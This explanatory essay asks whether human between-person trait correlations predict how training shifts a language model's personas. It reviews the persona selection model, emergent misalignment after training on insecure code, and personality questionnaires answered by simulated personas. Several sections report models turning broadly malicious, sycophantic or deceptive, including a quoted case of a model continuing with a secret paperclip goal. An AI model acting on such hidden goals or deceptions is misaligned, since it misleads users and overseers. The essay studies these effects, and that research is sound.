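# A language model as a population of characters: whether correlations between people predict how its alignment generalizes

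## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and, after further training, answers questions as an assistant. Its developers use a limited set of examples to train it towards traits they want, such as honesty, and other traits may change too. If honest people also tend to be kind, does training a model to be honest make it kind? This is a question about alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, including in situations the training never covered.

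Psychologists have many findings about which traits go together, but most come from comparing different people, whereas a trained model is a single thing that changes. The findings therefore may not predict how a model's alignment generalizes. Some writers reply that a model is more like a population of characters than like one individual, so comparisons between people are the right evidence after all. This population argument depends on the distinction between differences among people and changes within one person, which psychologists drew long before language models existed.

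### Between people and within a person

A between-person correlation describes how two traits go together across different people, each counted once. A within-person correlation describes how two traits or states go together across occasions in one person's life. The two can have opposite signs. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing as an example. People make more errors when forced to type faster, but faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones, because skill makes a typist both quick and accurate. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a diary study in which every participant feels less anxious after a drink, but participants who drink more are more anxious than those who drink less.

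Ergodicity is the condition under which statistics across people equal statistics over time within each person. The concept comes from thermodynamics, and Hamaker and Schuurman break it into two requirements. The process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and covariances do not change over time. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that every person follows the same process with the same average. The drinking example fails the second requirement even though everyone reacts to alcohol in the same way, because some people drink more and worry more than others all year round.

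The methodologist Peter Molenaar brought the concept into psychology in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), as an objection to the usual practice of pooling many people's scores and interpreting the pattern as if it described how a person works. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015), he restated the problem with a box of data whose three axes are persons, variables and occasions. One slice takes many persons at a single occasion, and another takes one person at many occasions. The variables need not be related in the same way in both slices. For normally distributed processes, the two structures match exactly when the two conditions above hold. If either fails, Molenaar concludes that there is "no lawful relation" between the structures. He expects learning and development almost never to meet the conditions, because they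 involve growth or decline.

The limited data available support him, at least in part. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that Fisher and colleagues compared group and individual statistics in six samples and found variances up to four times larger within individuals than across the group. Fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people, but some participants showed no correlation between the two over time, and a few tended to approach what they feared.

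Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that direct statistical inference between the group and individual levels is generally impossible, but they think group data can still help us understand individuals. For example, the evidence that smoking causes cancer, a process inside individual bodies, rests largely on comparisons between people. They propose a weaker inference. A theory of what happens inside a person usually implies some pattern across people, so the observed pattern can rule out theories even when it can't be read directly as a description of any one person. The population argument avoids Molenaar's objection in a different way. It is consistent with his point about individuals because it treats a language model as a population rather than an individual.

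### The dark factor

In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that the "dark" traits psychologists measure, such as narcissism and sadism, share a common core, which they named the dark factor of personality, or D. They defined D as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

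*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) summarizes the original evidence, which came from 93 questionnaire items covering nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, narcissism, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. The researchers fitted a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on one factor common to all the items and another specific to its trait. The answers supported a single general factor. Once that factor was in the model, the specific traits rarely helped predict other measures, least of all behaviour. The questionnaire had flaws. About a quarter of the items barely reflected the common factor, and only 10 of the 93 expressed the dark trait through disagreement, so a habit of agreeing with everything could have distorted the result.

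The 2019 study fixed much of this. It reworded about a third of the original items to balance the two directions and tested the pool on seven samples totaling more than 165,000 people. The resulting sets of 70, 35 and 16 items each still mapped onto a single factor. Scores on these sets were also associated with behavior, including whether people cheated to escape a boring task. The sample size should be interpreted with some care, because all but about 1,600 of the participants were volunteers who came to a website after press coverage of D.

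D is a between-person finding. People high in spitefulness, for example, also tend to be high in sadism. This does not imply that a person who becomes more spiteful also becomes more sadistic. The research on D goes further than most by also examining change, and Moshagen and colleagues report that changes in people's dark traits over four years could be traced back to changes in D. This evidence still comes from comparing people whose scores moved by different amounts, and it does not show what would happen if someone deliberately altered one trait. If the characters in a language model vary as these respondents did, and if training works by choosing among them, then training that makes a model more spiteful should also make it more sadistic and more entitled, and training against one dark trait should weaken the others.

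### One covariance in two parts

A piece of elementary probability, the law of total covariance, keeps the two kinds of correlation apart. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that a model writes as one of several personas, which are characters with traits that shape what it writes. A researcher scores each text on two traits, X and Y. Then:

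Cov(X, Y) = mean covariance within personas + covariance of persona means

Three equally probable personas might have average scores on X and Y of (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5), while inside each persona Y falls by 0.5 whenever X rises by 1. The covariance of the persona means is 8/3, or about 2.67. If X has a variance of 1 inside each persona, the covariance within personas is −0.5, and the total covariance is about 2.17. A researcher who pooled all the texts would see a clear positive association but not the negative one within each persona.

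Suppose a developer wants to raise the trained trait, X, by 2, starting from the middle persona. Switching to the highest persona gives (5, 5), so the untrained trait, Y, also rises by 2. Keeping the middle persona and pushing its X up by 2 gives (5, 2), so Y falls by 1. The second result assumes that the slope inside a persona reflects an effect of X on Y. If something else moved both traits from one occasion to the next, deliberately raising X might not lower Y.

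The first operation, selection, makes some personas more probable and others less probable without altering any of them. The second, character change, alters the traits of one persona while it remains the same persona.

Selection need not be all or nothing. Let training multiply the probability of each persona by its average score on X, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The three personas go from one third each to 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The average of X across the model's output rises from 3 to about 3.89, and the average of Y rises by exactly as much. More generally, when the reweighting depends on X in this straight-line fashion,

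change in mean Y ÷ change in mean X = covariance of persona means ÷ variance of persona means on X

and the covariance within personas drops out altogether. This is why selection, if that is what training does, makes between-persona statistics the right ones to use. The result has a condition attached. If the training examples favour personas that are honest and also blunt, the reweighting no longer depends on honesty alone, and the correlation between honesty and kindness will give the wrong forecast.

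The same identity applies to human questionnaires. A study that measures each person once mixes the two parts, so its correlations reflect lasting differences between people only to the extent that scores are stable from one occasion to the next. Scores on D are reasonably stable. Moshagen and colleagues found high retest reliability after about five weeks in a sample of only 77 people, and they report that people largely kept their rank order over four years.

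Neither part of the covariance determines the other, which is Molenaar's point in algebraic form. His two conditions, stationarity and homogeneity, also hold to different degrees in a language model than in a person. A model is nearly stationary by construction if its parameters are fixed and it starts every conversation afresh. Homogeneity fails if the personas have different averages, as a population of distinct characters is bound to.

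### From predicting text to simulating characters

The idea that a language model holds characters comes from how it learns. In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the model adjusts its parameters to predict what comes next in documents from a vast body of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the alignment blog of the AI developer Anthropic, explains why this produces more than a store of phrases. To predict the worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some method of multiplication. To predict the next lines of a speech by Barack Obama, it needs a model of Obama, and to predict a forum thread, it needs a separate model of each participant's aims and manner.

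In their example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, neither of which is a fact about the model. The model uses the same parameters to write both of them and many other characters, and the text so far determines which one it is writing.

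Marks and colleagues trace this picture to earlier writers, including Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous author janus (2022), and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). The picture also applies to chat systems. If a developer lays out a document as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and has the model continue the assistant's lines, the assistant is one more character in a text. Post-training, the phase after pretraining, adjusts the model's parameters so that this character's answers are more helpful and less harmful. The character, usually called the Assistant, is distinct from the model that produces it, much as David is distinct from the author of the story.

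Researchers have not settled whether this makes a model a population. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a probability distribution from which each answer draws a different individual. They found earlier work divided between the two readings and adopted each in turn in their experiments. They also noted a practical advantage of the population reading, which is that telling a model to answer as various personas creates the variation that statistical methods need. However, nobody had shown how such instructions affect the validity of a personality test.

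### The argument in four steps

This section assembles the population argument below from separate sources, and the whole argument should not be attributed to any one of them.

1. A pre-trained language model can simulate many personas.
2. Across those personas, traits covary roughly as they do across people.
3. Training selects among the personas.
4. Therefore human between-person correlations predict which other traits will change when training changes one.

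The first premise comes from Marks and colleagues and is the least disputed of the four. Their list of what a model can simulate includes real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. The breadth of this list supports the first premise but is a problem for the second.

The nearest source for the second premise is *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how malicious personas arise in AI systems. It loosely defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities", meaning bundles of traits that are correlated in the pre-training data. Where personas are human-like, it suggests reasoning about them with "human priors", or what we already expect of people. But correlations in text are not the same as correlations among people. Novelists may combine cruelty, vanity and dishonesty in their villains more often than these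 traits occur together in real people, and training data overrepresents people who write a lot. A commenter on the essay adds that the author a text implies may not be a real person. A chat log without usernames seems to have one author when it has many, and a machine translation implies an author who never existed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the personas that matter for alignment may be partly specific to AI, and expects that researchers could still study their traits and correlations with methods from psychology. That is a reasonable research plan, but it means the correlations would have to come from measurements on the model. A human sample such as the one behind D would supply hypotheses at most.

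The sources differ most from the simple form of the argument on the third premise. Marks and colleagues say that post-training "elicits and refines" the Assistant, but only "elicits" describes selection. Refining a persona may well be character change, which was enough to reverse the sign of the effect in the numerical example above. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the Assistant, to a first approximation, a recombination of existing personas. A recombination is also a new character, and its traits need not go together as they did in the characters it came from.

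The kind of training matters too. The same essay says in a footnote that its description probably fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards success. One commenter goes further and argues that the picture of a model as a simulator of arbitrary personas has become misleading. He thinks that long reinforcement learning on tasks in which a model acts and then receives the results should push it towards a self-model and a central "I". Such a model could still play other parts, as most people can, but it would have one character of its own. If he is right, Molenaar's objection applies in full again, because there would be an individual whose changes the group data do not describe.

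The conclusion needs the second and third premises together. Marks and colleagues use much the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after further training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. They suggest that the two behaviours are connected because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This uses a claim about differences between people to predict how one model will behave. The prediction could succeed even if the human correlations were only roughly right, provided that they had the right sign and that training mostly selected among characters. Predicting how much a second trait will change requires considerably stronger versions of both premises.

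### Four kinds of covariation

Two traits can "go together" in a language model in several senses. A researcher can compare many personas from one model, or many conversations with one persona. The opening question about honesty and kindness instead compares the default character before and after training, which is an experiment, like forcing people to type faster. The personas' average scores would predict the result if training only selected among existing personas, but they might not if it did anything else.

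The fourth comparison is across separately trained models, counting each one once. This is a between-person correlation if each model's default character stands for a person. If each model stands for a population, it is more like a correlation between national averages, which can differ from the correlation among the citizens of any one country. The sample is also unusual, because developers tend to aim for similar assistants, so it misses most of the range covered by the personas inside each model.

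| Covariation | What a researcher compares | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Across personas | Many characters simulated by one model, each counted once | Between-person correlation, as in the studies of D |
| Across occasions within one persona | Many conversations with the same character | Within-person correlation, as in a diary study |
| Across traits when training changes the default character | The Assistant before and after training on one trait, scored on the others | An intervention on one trait of a person, with the other traits measured before and after |
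| Across separately trained models | The default characters of many models, each model counted once | Correlation across people with different upbringings, or across national averages if each model counts as a population |

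## The persona selection model: training as a choice among characters

The population argument depends on the claim that training selects among personas a model already has. Marks and colleagues stated this claim most fully in February 2026 with the persona selection model, a theory they offer as a way to predict what an assistant will do in situations its training never covered.

### Two claims and a question

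According to the theory, pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas, so the model treats some characters as more probable than others at any point in a text. Post-training then updates that distribution for one role, the Assistant. At the start, the Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on an input x paired with a response y raises the probability of characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can affect which version of the Assistant answers.

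To predict what a training example will teach, Marks and colleagues recommend asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" This can lead to a different choice of examples than judging each response by itself. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The developer could train it to reply that it doesn't know of any instructions, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, and the theory predicts that training on that lie will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

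### A comparison between people

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by saying that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This is a between-person claim, which compares different people. It implies that people who slip security flaws into other people's programs are more malicious on average than people who don't, but not that writing a flawed program makes anyone more malicious. A lecturer who writes one for a security class, for example, is no crueller afterwards.

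In another of their examples, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the number of American states as 38. Old names and old facts go together across authors who have written about birds, because both depend on when the author lived. They don't go together within one author's life, since a modern birdwatcher who took up the old names would still know that there are 50 states.

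The Center on Long-Term Risk, which defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities", expects a model trained on some of a persona's traits to show the rest. One of its illustrations is a toy experiment by Fabien Roger, in which a first round of training gave a model a "persona" that writes a particular set of passwords. Further training on some of the passwords then led the model to produce the others. The passwords were connected only because the earlier training had grouped them together. If personas work this way, how a model generalizes depends on the correlations it has learned, whether or not they also hold among people.

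### Bayes' rule over characters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this reasoning into arithmetic. For a persona z and a training example (x, y):

P(z | x, y) = P(y | x, z) × P(z) ÷ Σ P(y | x, z′) × P(z′)

A persona's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the chance that it would have given the response, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

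Suppose 95% of the characters who might be the Assistant are careful and 5% are malicious. Careful characters write insecure code unasked with probability 0.02, and malicious ones with probability 0.60. The odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 19. One insecure program multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30, which gives 30 to 19, or a probability of 0.61. A second insecure program raises the odds to 900 to 19, or a probability of 0.98.

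Suppose the characters also differ in a behaviour that isn't part of the training. Malicious characters give cruel answers to 40% of unrelated questions, and careful characters to 1%. Within each character, the answers it gives are independent of the code it writes.

| Training examples | Probability of "malicious" | Expected rate of cruel answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 3% |
| One insecure program, unasked | 0.61 | 25% |
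| Two insecure programs, unasked | 0.98 | 39% |
| Insecure programs that the user asked for | 0.05 | 3% |

Cruel answers become far more common, although neither character has changed. A malicious character still gives them 40% of the time. Under pure selection, the whole increase must come from the difference between the characters.

In the last row, the user asked for insecure code, and both types comply equally often. The program is therefore no evidence of which type wrote it, and the probabilities don't change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers reword training requests so that a bad response no longer implies a bad character.

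One objection is that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If the example instead has 80% careful characters, 15% careless and 5% malicious, and the careless write insecure code as often as the malicious, one program raises the probability of "malicious" from 0.05 to 0.22. Further programs can't raise it above 0.25, because they don't help distinguish malicious characters from careless ones. The theory still predicts an increase whenever malicious characters write such code more often than the average character does. But the size of the increase depends on the mix of characters in the model, which nobody has measured, and this leaves considerable room to fit the theory to results after the fact.

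### From types to traits

Most traits vary by degree. Let X and Y be the average scores of each persona on honesty and kindness, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then each persona's kindness can be written as

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of X. Fixing honesty at the value x leaves the average of E at zero, so

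E[Y | X = x] = ρx

If the between-person correlation ρ between honesty and kindness is 0.5, and training picks out characters two standard deviations above average in honesty, their kindness will average one standard deviation above the mean. About 12% will still be less kind than the average character. So even if the correlation between people also holds for characters, it would predict any single character's kindness only loosely.

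Training examples never reveal a character's honesty exactly. If traits are jointly normal, though, ambiguous examples reduce the shifts in honesty and kindness by the same proportion, because any reweighting that depends on honesty alone, linear or not, shifts kindness ρ times as much as honesty.

### Selection and character change as a formula

*R²A* (2026), a paper on fitting a model's persona to its task, provides notation for separating selection from character change. It writes the probability that a model produces an output τ as

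π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) × P(τ | x, z) dz

where x is the task and its context, p is any description of a persona supplied from outside, and z is the persona that the model adopts. The term q gives the probability of adopting each persona, and P describes how that persona behaves. Pure selection changes q and leaves P alone. Character change alters P for at least one persona.

*R²A* treats the equation as a description of behaviour and does not assume that the network has separate parts for the two terms. A change in one term is therefore hard to tell from a change in the other by observing behaviour. In the example with two types, suppose that training raises the rate of insecure code from 4.9% to 30%. The probability of "malicious" may have risen to 0.48, which would also raise the rate of cruel answers elsewhere from 3% to 20%. Or the careful characters may have started to write insecure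 code 28% of the time but stayed careful in everything else, which would leave cruel answers at 3%. Measuring an untrained behaviour can distinguish these two cases, but it can't distinguish selection from a character change that affects both behaviours. That requires other evidence, such as whether the model's other characters have changed too.

### Why gradient descent is not Bayes' rule

Correlations between traits in people predict the effect of training only if three conditions hold, and each can fail. Post-training must act like conditioning on evidence, the target character must lie within the range the model has learned, and traits must correlate across the model's characters as they do across people.

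Developers train models by gradient descent. The procedure calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of the desired response, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It does this without computing the probability of any persona.

In the example with two types, suppose the model has three adjustable numbers, which are the log odds that the Assistant is malicious and the log odds that each type of character writes insecure code. When the model is trained on one insecure program, the gradient of the program's log probability is 0.56 for the first number, 0.38 for the careful character's log odds and 0.24 for the malicious character's. All three are positive, so a single training step makes "malicious" more probable and also makes the careful character more likely to write insecure code. Bayes' rule would change only the first number.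 The exact values depend on how the example is set up, but nothing in the training procedure holds the characters fixed while their probabilities change.

Even if a developer froze the characters and trained only their probabilities, training could change those probabilities by the wrong amount. With a step size of 0.1, training on one program would raise the probability of "malicious" from 5% to about 5.3%, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 61%. Hundreds of passes over the same program would push the probability towards certainty, although repeating a document adds no new evidence. In a real network, the same parameters also produce every character, so a change meant for one can spread to others.

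### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning as changes of belief

Prompting is the method that has come closest to Bayes' rule in experiments. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed the small open model Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist would. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text. They fitted the results with

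log odds of the target persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

where b represents the starting odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. Examples act as evidence and steering acts as a change in the prior, and the two effects add up. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

The exponent departs from the simplest form of the theory, in which every example is independent evidence and the log odds grow in proportion to N, as in the arithmetic above. With the exponent, they grow more slowly. If α were 0.5, for instance, a hundred examples would count only ten times as much as one. The experiment also compared a single target persona with everything else, so it can't show whether evidence of narcissism makes psychopathy more probable. Its main tests leave out fine-tuning, which is the case that matters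 for training.

Fine-tuning also generalizes in a regular way, but one belief about the persona does not seem to explain the pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. They converted each rate with the probit transform, which gives the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution falls. The transformed rates on the trained topic and on another topic fell close to a straight line across models and most training settings. For unsafe advice on medicine and on do-it-yourself repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation.

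Training would produce a line like this if it shifted the average of a normally distributed trait and each topic had its own threshold for an unsafe answer. Either selection among many characters or a change in one character could cause that shift. Restricting which layers of the network could change gave a more telling result. Training only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37 for medicine and repairs, against 0.63 for the first three, and the later layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics. If training only raised the probability of an unsafe persona, that probability would determine the rates of unsafe answers on both topics, and the choice of layers would not matter. Steering did not reproduce the pattern, so it is not interchangeable with fine-tuning as a way of shifting one belief. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. All of these measurements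 compare one trait across topics, which is a weaker test than measuring whether a change in one trait carries over to another.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tests the Bayesian reading more directly. He contrasts an inference account, in which training data are evidence about their author, with an accumulation account, in which broad changes are a by-product of optimization. He compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on identical code framed as teaching material. The unframed code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the framed code did on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a step on harmless chat pushed in the same direction more strongly than the insecure code did. Harmless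 chat should be evidence of a harmless author, so most of the first step must reflect something other than inference about the author.

Other results in the same paper give the inference account mixed support. After full training, the models trained on teaching material gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the unframed code (4.5 to 8.0% against 1.8 to 5.2%). But spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the added variety alone could explain. This fits the inference account well, since someone who gives bad advice on several subjects is more likely to mean harm than someone who gives it on one. Nadaf works alone and used one model of 14 billion parameters, so how much each account explains could differ in other studies.

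The format of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while training on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. This counts against the idea that any malicious text will make a model malicious. The persona selection model can explain the difference, because a hostile reply in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a hostile document is evidence about whoever wrote it.

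### Whether the characters stay the same

If training is pure selection, it changes only who the Assistant is, and any other character the model plays, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, should answer as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models play 100 such characters before and after training on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each character answered 30 questions about moral judgements on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times.

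In GPT-4o, the share of characters' answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Averaged over four model families, the consistency score (the inverse of the typical spread across repeats) fell by 75% with insecure code and by 60% with secure code. GPT-4o still gave the right answer every time on a simple task with the same answer format, so it had not merely lost the ability to follow instructions.

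Costa and Vicente accept that the Assistant may also have shifted towards a darker character. They argue that such a shift can't fully explain the results, because the original model scores low on care and fairness when it plays a toxic character, whereas most models trained on insecure code still scored high on both when given no character to play. The large changes after harmless training complicate this interpretation, since they suggest that much of the damage comes from this kind of fine-tuning in general. The results are still a problem for pure selection because, in the notation of *R²A*, training changed P for characters who never appeared in the training data.

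Ordinary training stages seem to do something similar. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares models before and after stages of training and measures how strongly 57 persona attributes affect the models' answers. Training changed some of these effects more than others. In six of seven comparisons, scaling each attribute's effect on each task separately predicted answers to new questions better than scaling all the effects by the same factor.

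### The range of characters and their correlations

Conditioning can make a rare character common, but it can't create one whose initial probability was zero. It is also unreliable near the edge of the range. If honesty is normally distributed across personas, about 1 in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 3.5 million is more than five. A developer who wants an assistant more honest than almost anyone is relying on a correlation estimated from much more ordinary people.

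There is evidence that pre-training already supplies many of the relevant traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions associated with traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished model, which suggests that post-training uses them rather than building its own. But developers also want traits that few characters in human writing have. Marks and colleagues give the examples of comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. They suggest adding stories about AI systems with such traits to the training data, which would add new characters to the population. Surveys of people cannot show how honesty correlates with comfort with being copied.

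The model's correlations can also differ from those found in people, even where human data exist. When Marks and colleagues started a response by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training rewarded this goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model's association between being an AI with a secret and wanting paperclips comes from what people have written about machines. Developers can also alter such associations. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pre-training data led to worse behaviour after post-training.

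### What the theory's authors leave open

Marks and colleagues call the view that fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. One reason is that some internal features appear only after post-training, although these made up less than 1% of the features in one study they cite. They don't know whether such features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch.

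In Anthropic's summary of the theory, Marks and colleagues place the refinements made by post-training only "roughly" within the space of existing personas. Their main analogy allows for larger changes: they compare personas to the forelimb of an early vertebrate, which evolution adapted into very different limbs in its descendants. A modified limb need not keep the proportions of the original. If post-training changes characters in the same way, an assistant could remain recognizably human-like but be honest without being kind, or the reverse.

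Post-training may change a model more when there is more of it. The essay cites one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect longer post-training to teach models more new things, but they did not find the theory less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased the amount of post-training. They also leave open whether an assistant could have goals that belong to no persona.

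*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the theory does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning. Correlations between human traits describe people whose traits are fairly stable, but an assistant that is honest in one conversation and deceptive in the next may have no stable level of honesty from which to predict its kindness.

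## Personality questionnaires answered by many prompted personas

The second premise of the population argument is that traits covary across a model's personas roughly as they do across people. Researchers can test this by having a model complete a personality questionnaire as many different characters, then analysing the answers as they would those of a human sample. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) point out in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* that the answers must reproduce how much people vary and how their traits are organized, as well as give plausible scores.

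### One hundred personas in 2023

Sühr and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 60 statements, 12 for each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Each persona was a few short statements, such as being a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga every day. The researchers collected 100 completed questionnaires in each of three settings. In the first, each prompt contained a persona and a single questionnaire statement. In the second, the prompt also included the model's earlier answers. In the third, the researchers used no personas, fixed the first answer and had the model complete the rest.

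Without a persona or a fixed first answer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most statements on every run, even at higher temperatures, which make output more random. This is evidence against the version of the population view in which each run draws a new individual from a varied population, since the runs should then have differed as people do.

Without a persona prompt, a chat model mostly answers as the same character each time, and this also holds for a newer model, GPT-5. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports a standard deviation of 0.18 for GPT-5's agreeableness across 20 repeated runs, compared with 0.72 across people.

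Answers varied between personas, but they did not correlate the way human answers do. In people, answers to the BFI-2 form five blocks, one for each trait, because answers to statements about the same trait correlate mainly with one another. None of the three models showed these blocks in any setting. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between statements that express a trait and statements that express its opposite. On an index of fit where 0.95 is acceptable, the five-factor structure scored at most 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for Llama 2. Human answers to a similar questionnaire scored only 0.71, so the structure is an imperfect description of people too.

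Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. A questionnaire is measurement invariant if respondents with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without this, an unusual pattern of correlations could mean that the personas' traits covary differently from people's, or that the statements don't measure those traits in a model at all. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also used few completed questionnaires for a test with 60 statements, and a persona's job and hobbies are weak evidence of its character.

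A separate experiment treated each model as an individual and measured its tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It used a 50-item questionnaire and compared answers to statements that express a trait with reverse-scored answers to statements that express its opposite. The difference averages about zero in people and would be 4 for a respondent who strongly agreed with every statement. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89% of roughly a million human respondents, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

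### Reliable scores in larger models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), a later version of which covers 18 models, including GPT-4o. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing each statement and five answer formats to make 1,250 profiles per model. Under each profile, the model answered two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 statements, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

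In GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. The correlations were weaker in smaller models, and in base models, which have had only pre-training, they averaged between −0.01 and 0.05.

These findings are compatible with the missing five-factor pattern. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, is high when the answers to a scale's statements agree with one another. If one broad tendency drove every answer, all five scales could have a high alpha without measuring five traits. Sühr and colleagues found alphas of 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, above the human value of 0.87, in the same data that lacked the five-factor pattern. They suggest that the results may also disagree because a 300-item questionnaire tends to be more reliable than a 60-item one, and because PaLM may simulate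 people better than the models they tested.

The two papers partly agree about GPT-3.5, which both tested. Serapio-García and colleagues report that its scores for matching traits correlated at 0.84, which was 0.28 above the average absolute correlation between different traits and short of the 0.40 difference they required. Subtracting gives an average of about 0.56 between different traits, so the traits overlapped heavily. The same subtraction gives 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for the largest Flan-PaLM, which separate the traits better but still show considerable overlap. For comparison, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, found correlations of −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism and 0.39 between conscientiousness and extraversion in 94 people, and most researchers regard the Big Five as only weakly correlated overall.

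Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) also found more structure than the 2023 experiment did. Using GPT-4, they recovered a coherent and reliable set of personality factors from 310 simulated characters with written biographies.

However, for the 11 related tests, Serapio-García and colleagues counted a correlation as valid if it matched or exceeded the human one. A model would still pass if the correlation between agreeableness and a lack of aggression were twice as strong across its personas as it is across people.

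### Simulated people who are too consistent

Correlations that are too strong are a problem. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. GPT-4's answers were more internally consistent than those people's own answers, and the factors in them were more distinct.

The size of the effect can be estimated from the alphas above. For a scale of k statements whose answers have an average correlation of r,

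alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 12 statements per trait, the human alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.36 between statements. When the models could see their earlier answers, the implied correlation was 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.57 for Llama 2. When each statement appeared in a new conversation, it fell to 0.43 for GPT-4 and to 0.32 for Llama 2, slightly below the human figure. At least for Llama 2, much of the excess over the human figure seems to come from answering in line with earlier answers. GPT-3.5 was less consistent than people in both settings.

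Models may also have seen the questionnaires during training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) discusses the concern that pre-training data contain both the statements and the scoring rules. A model that has learned which statements belong to a trait could answer them all consistently, whereas a real extravert might love parties but hate public speaking. To guard against this, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) includes a questionnaire on dark traits that was published after the tested models' training data ended.

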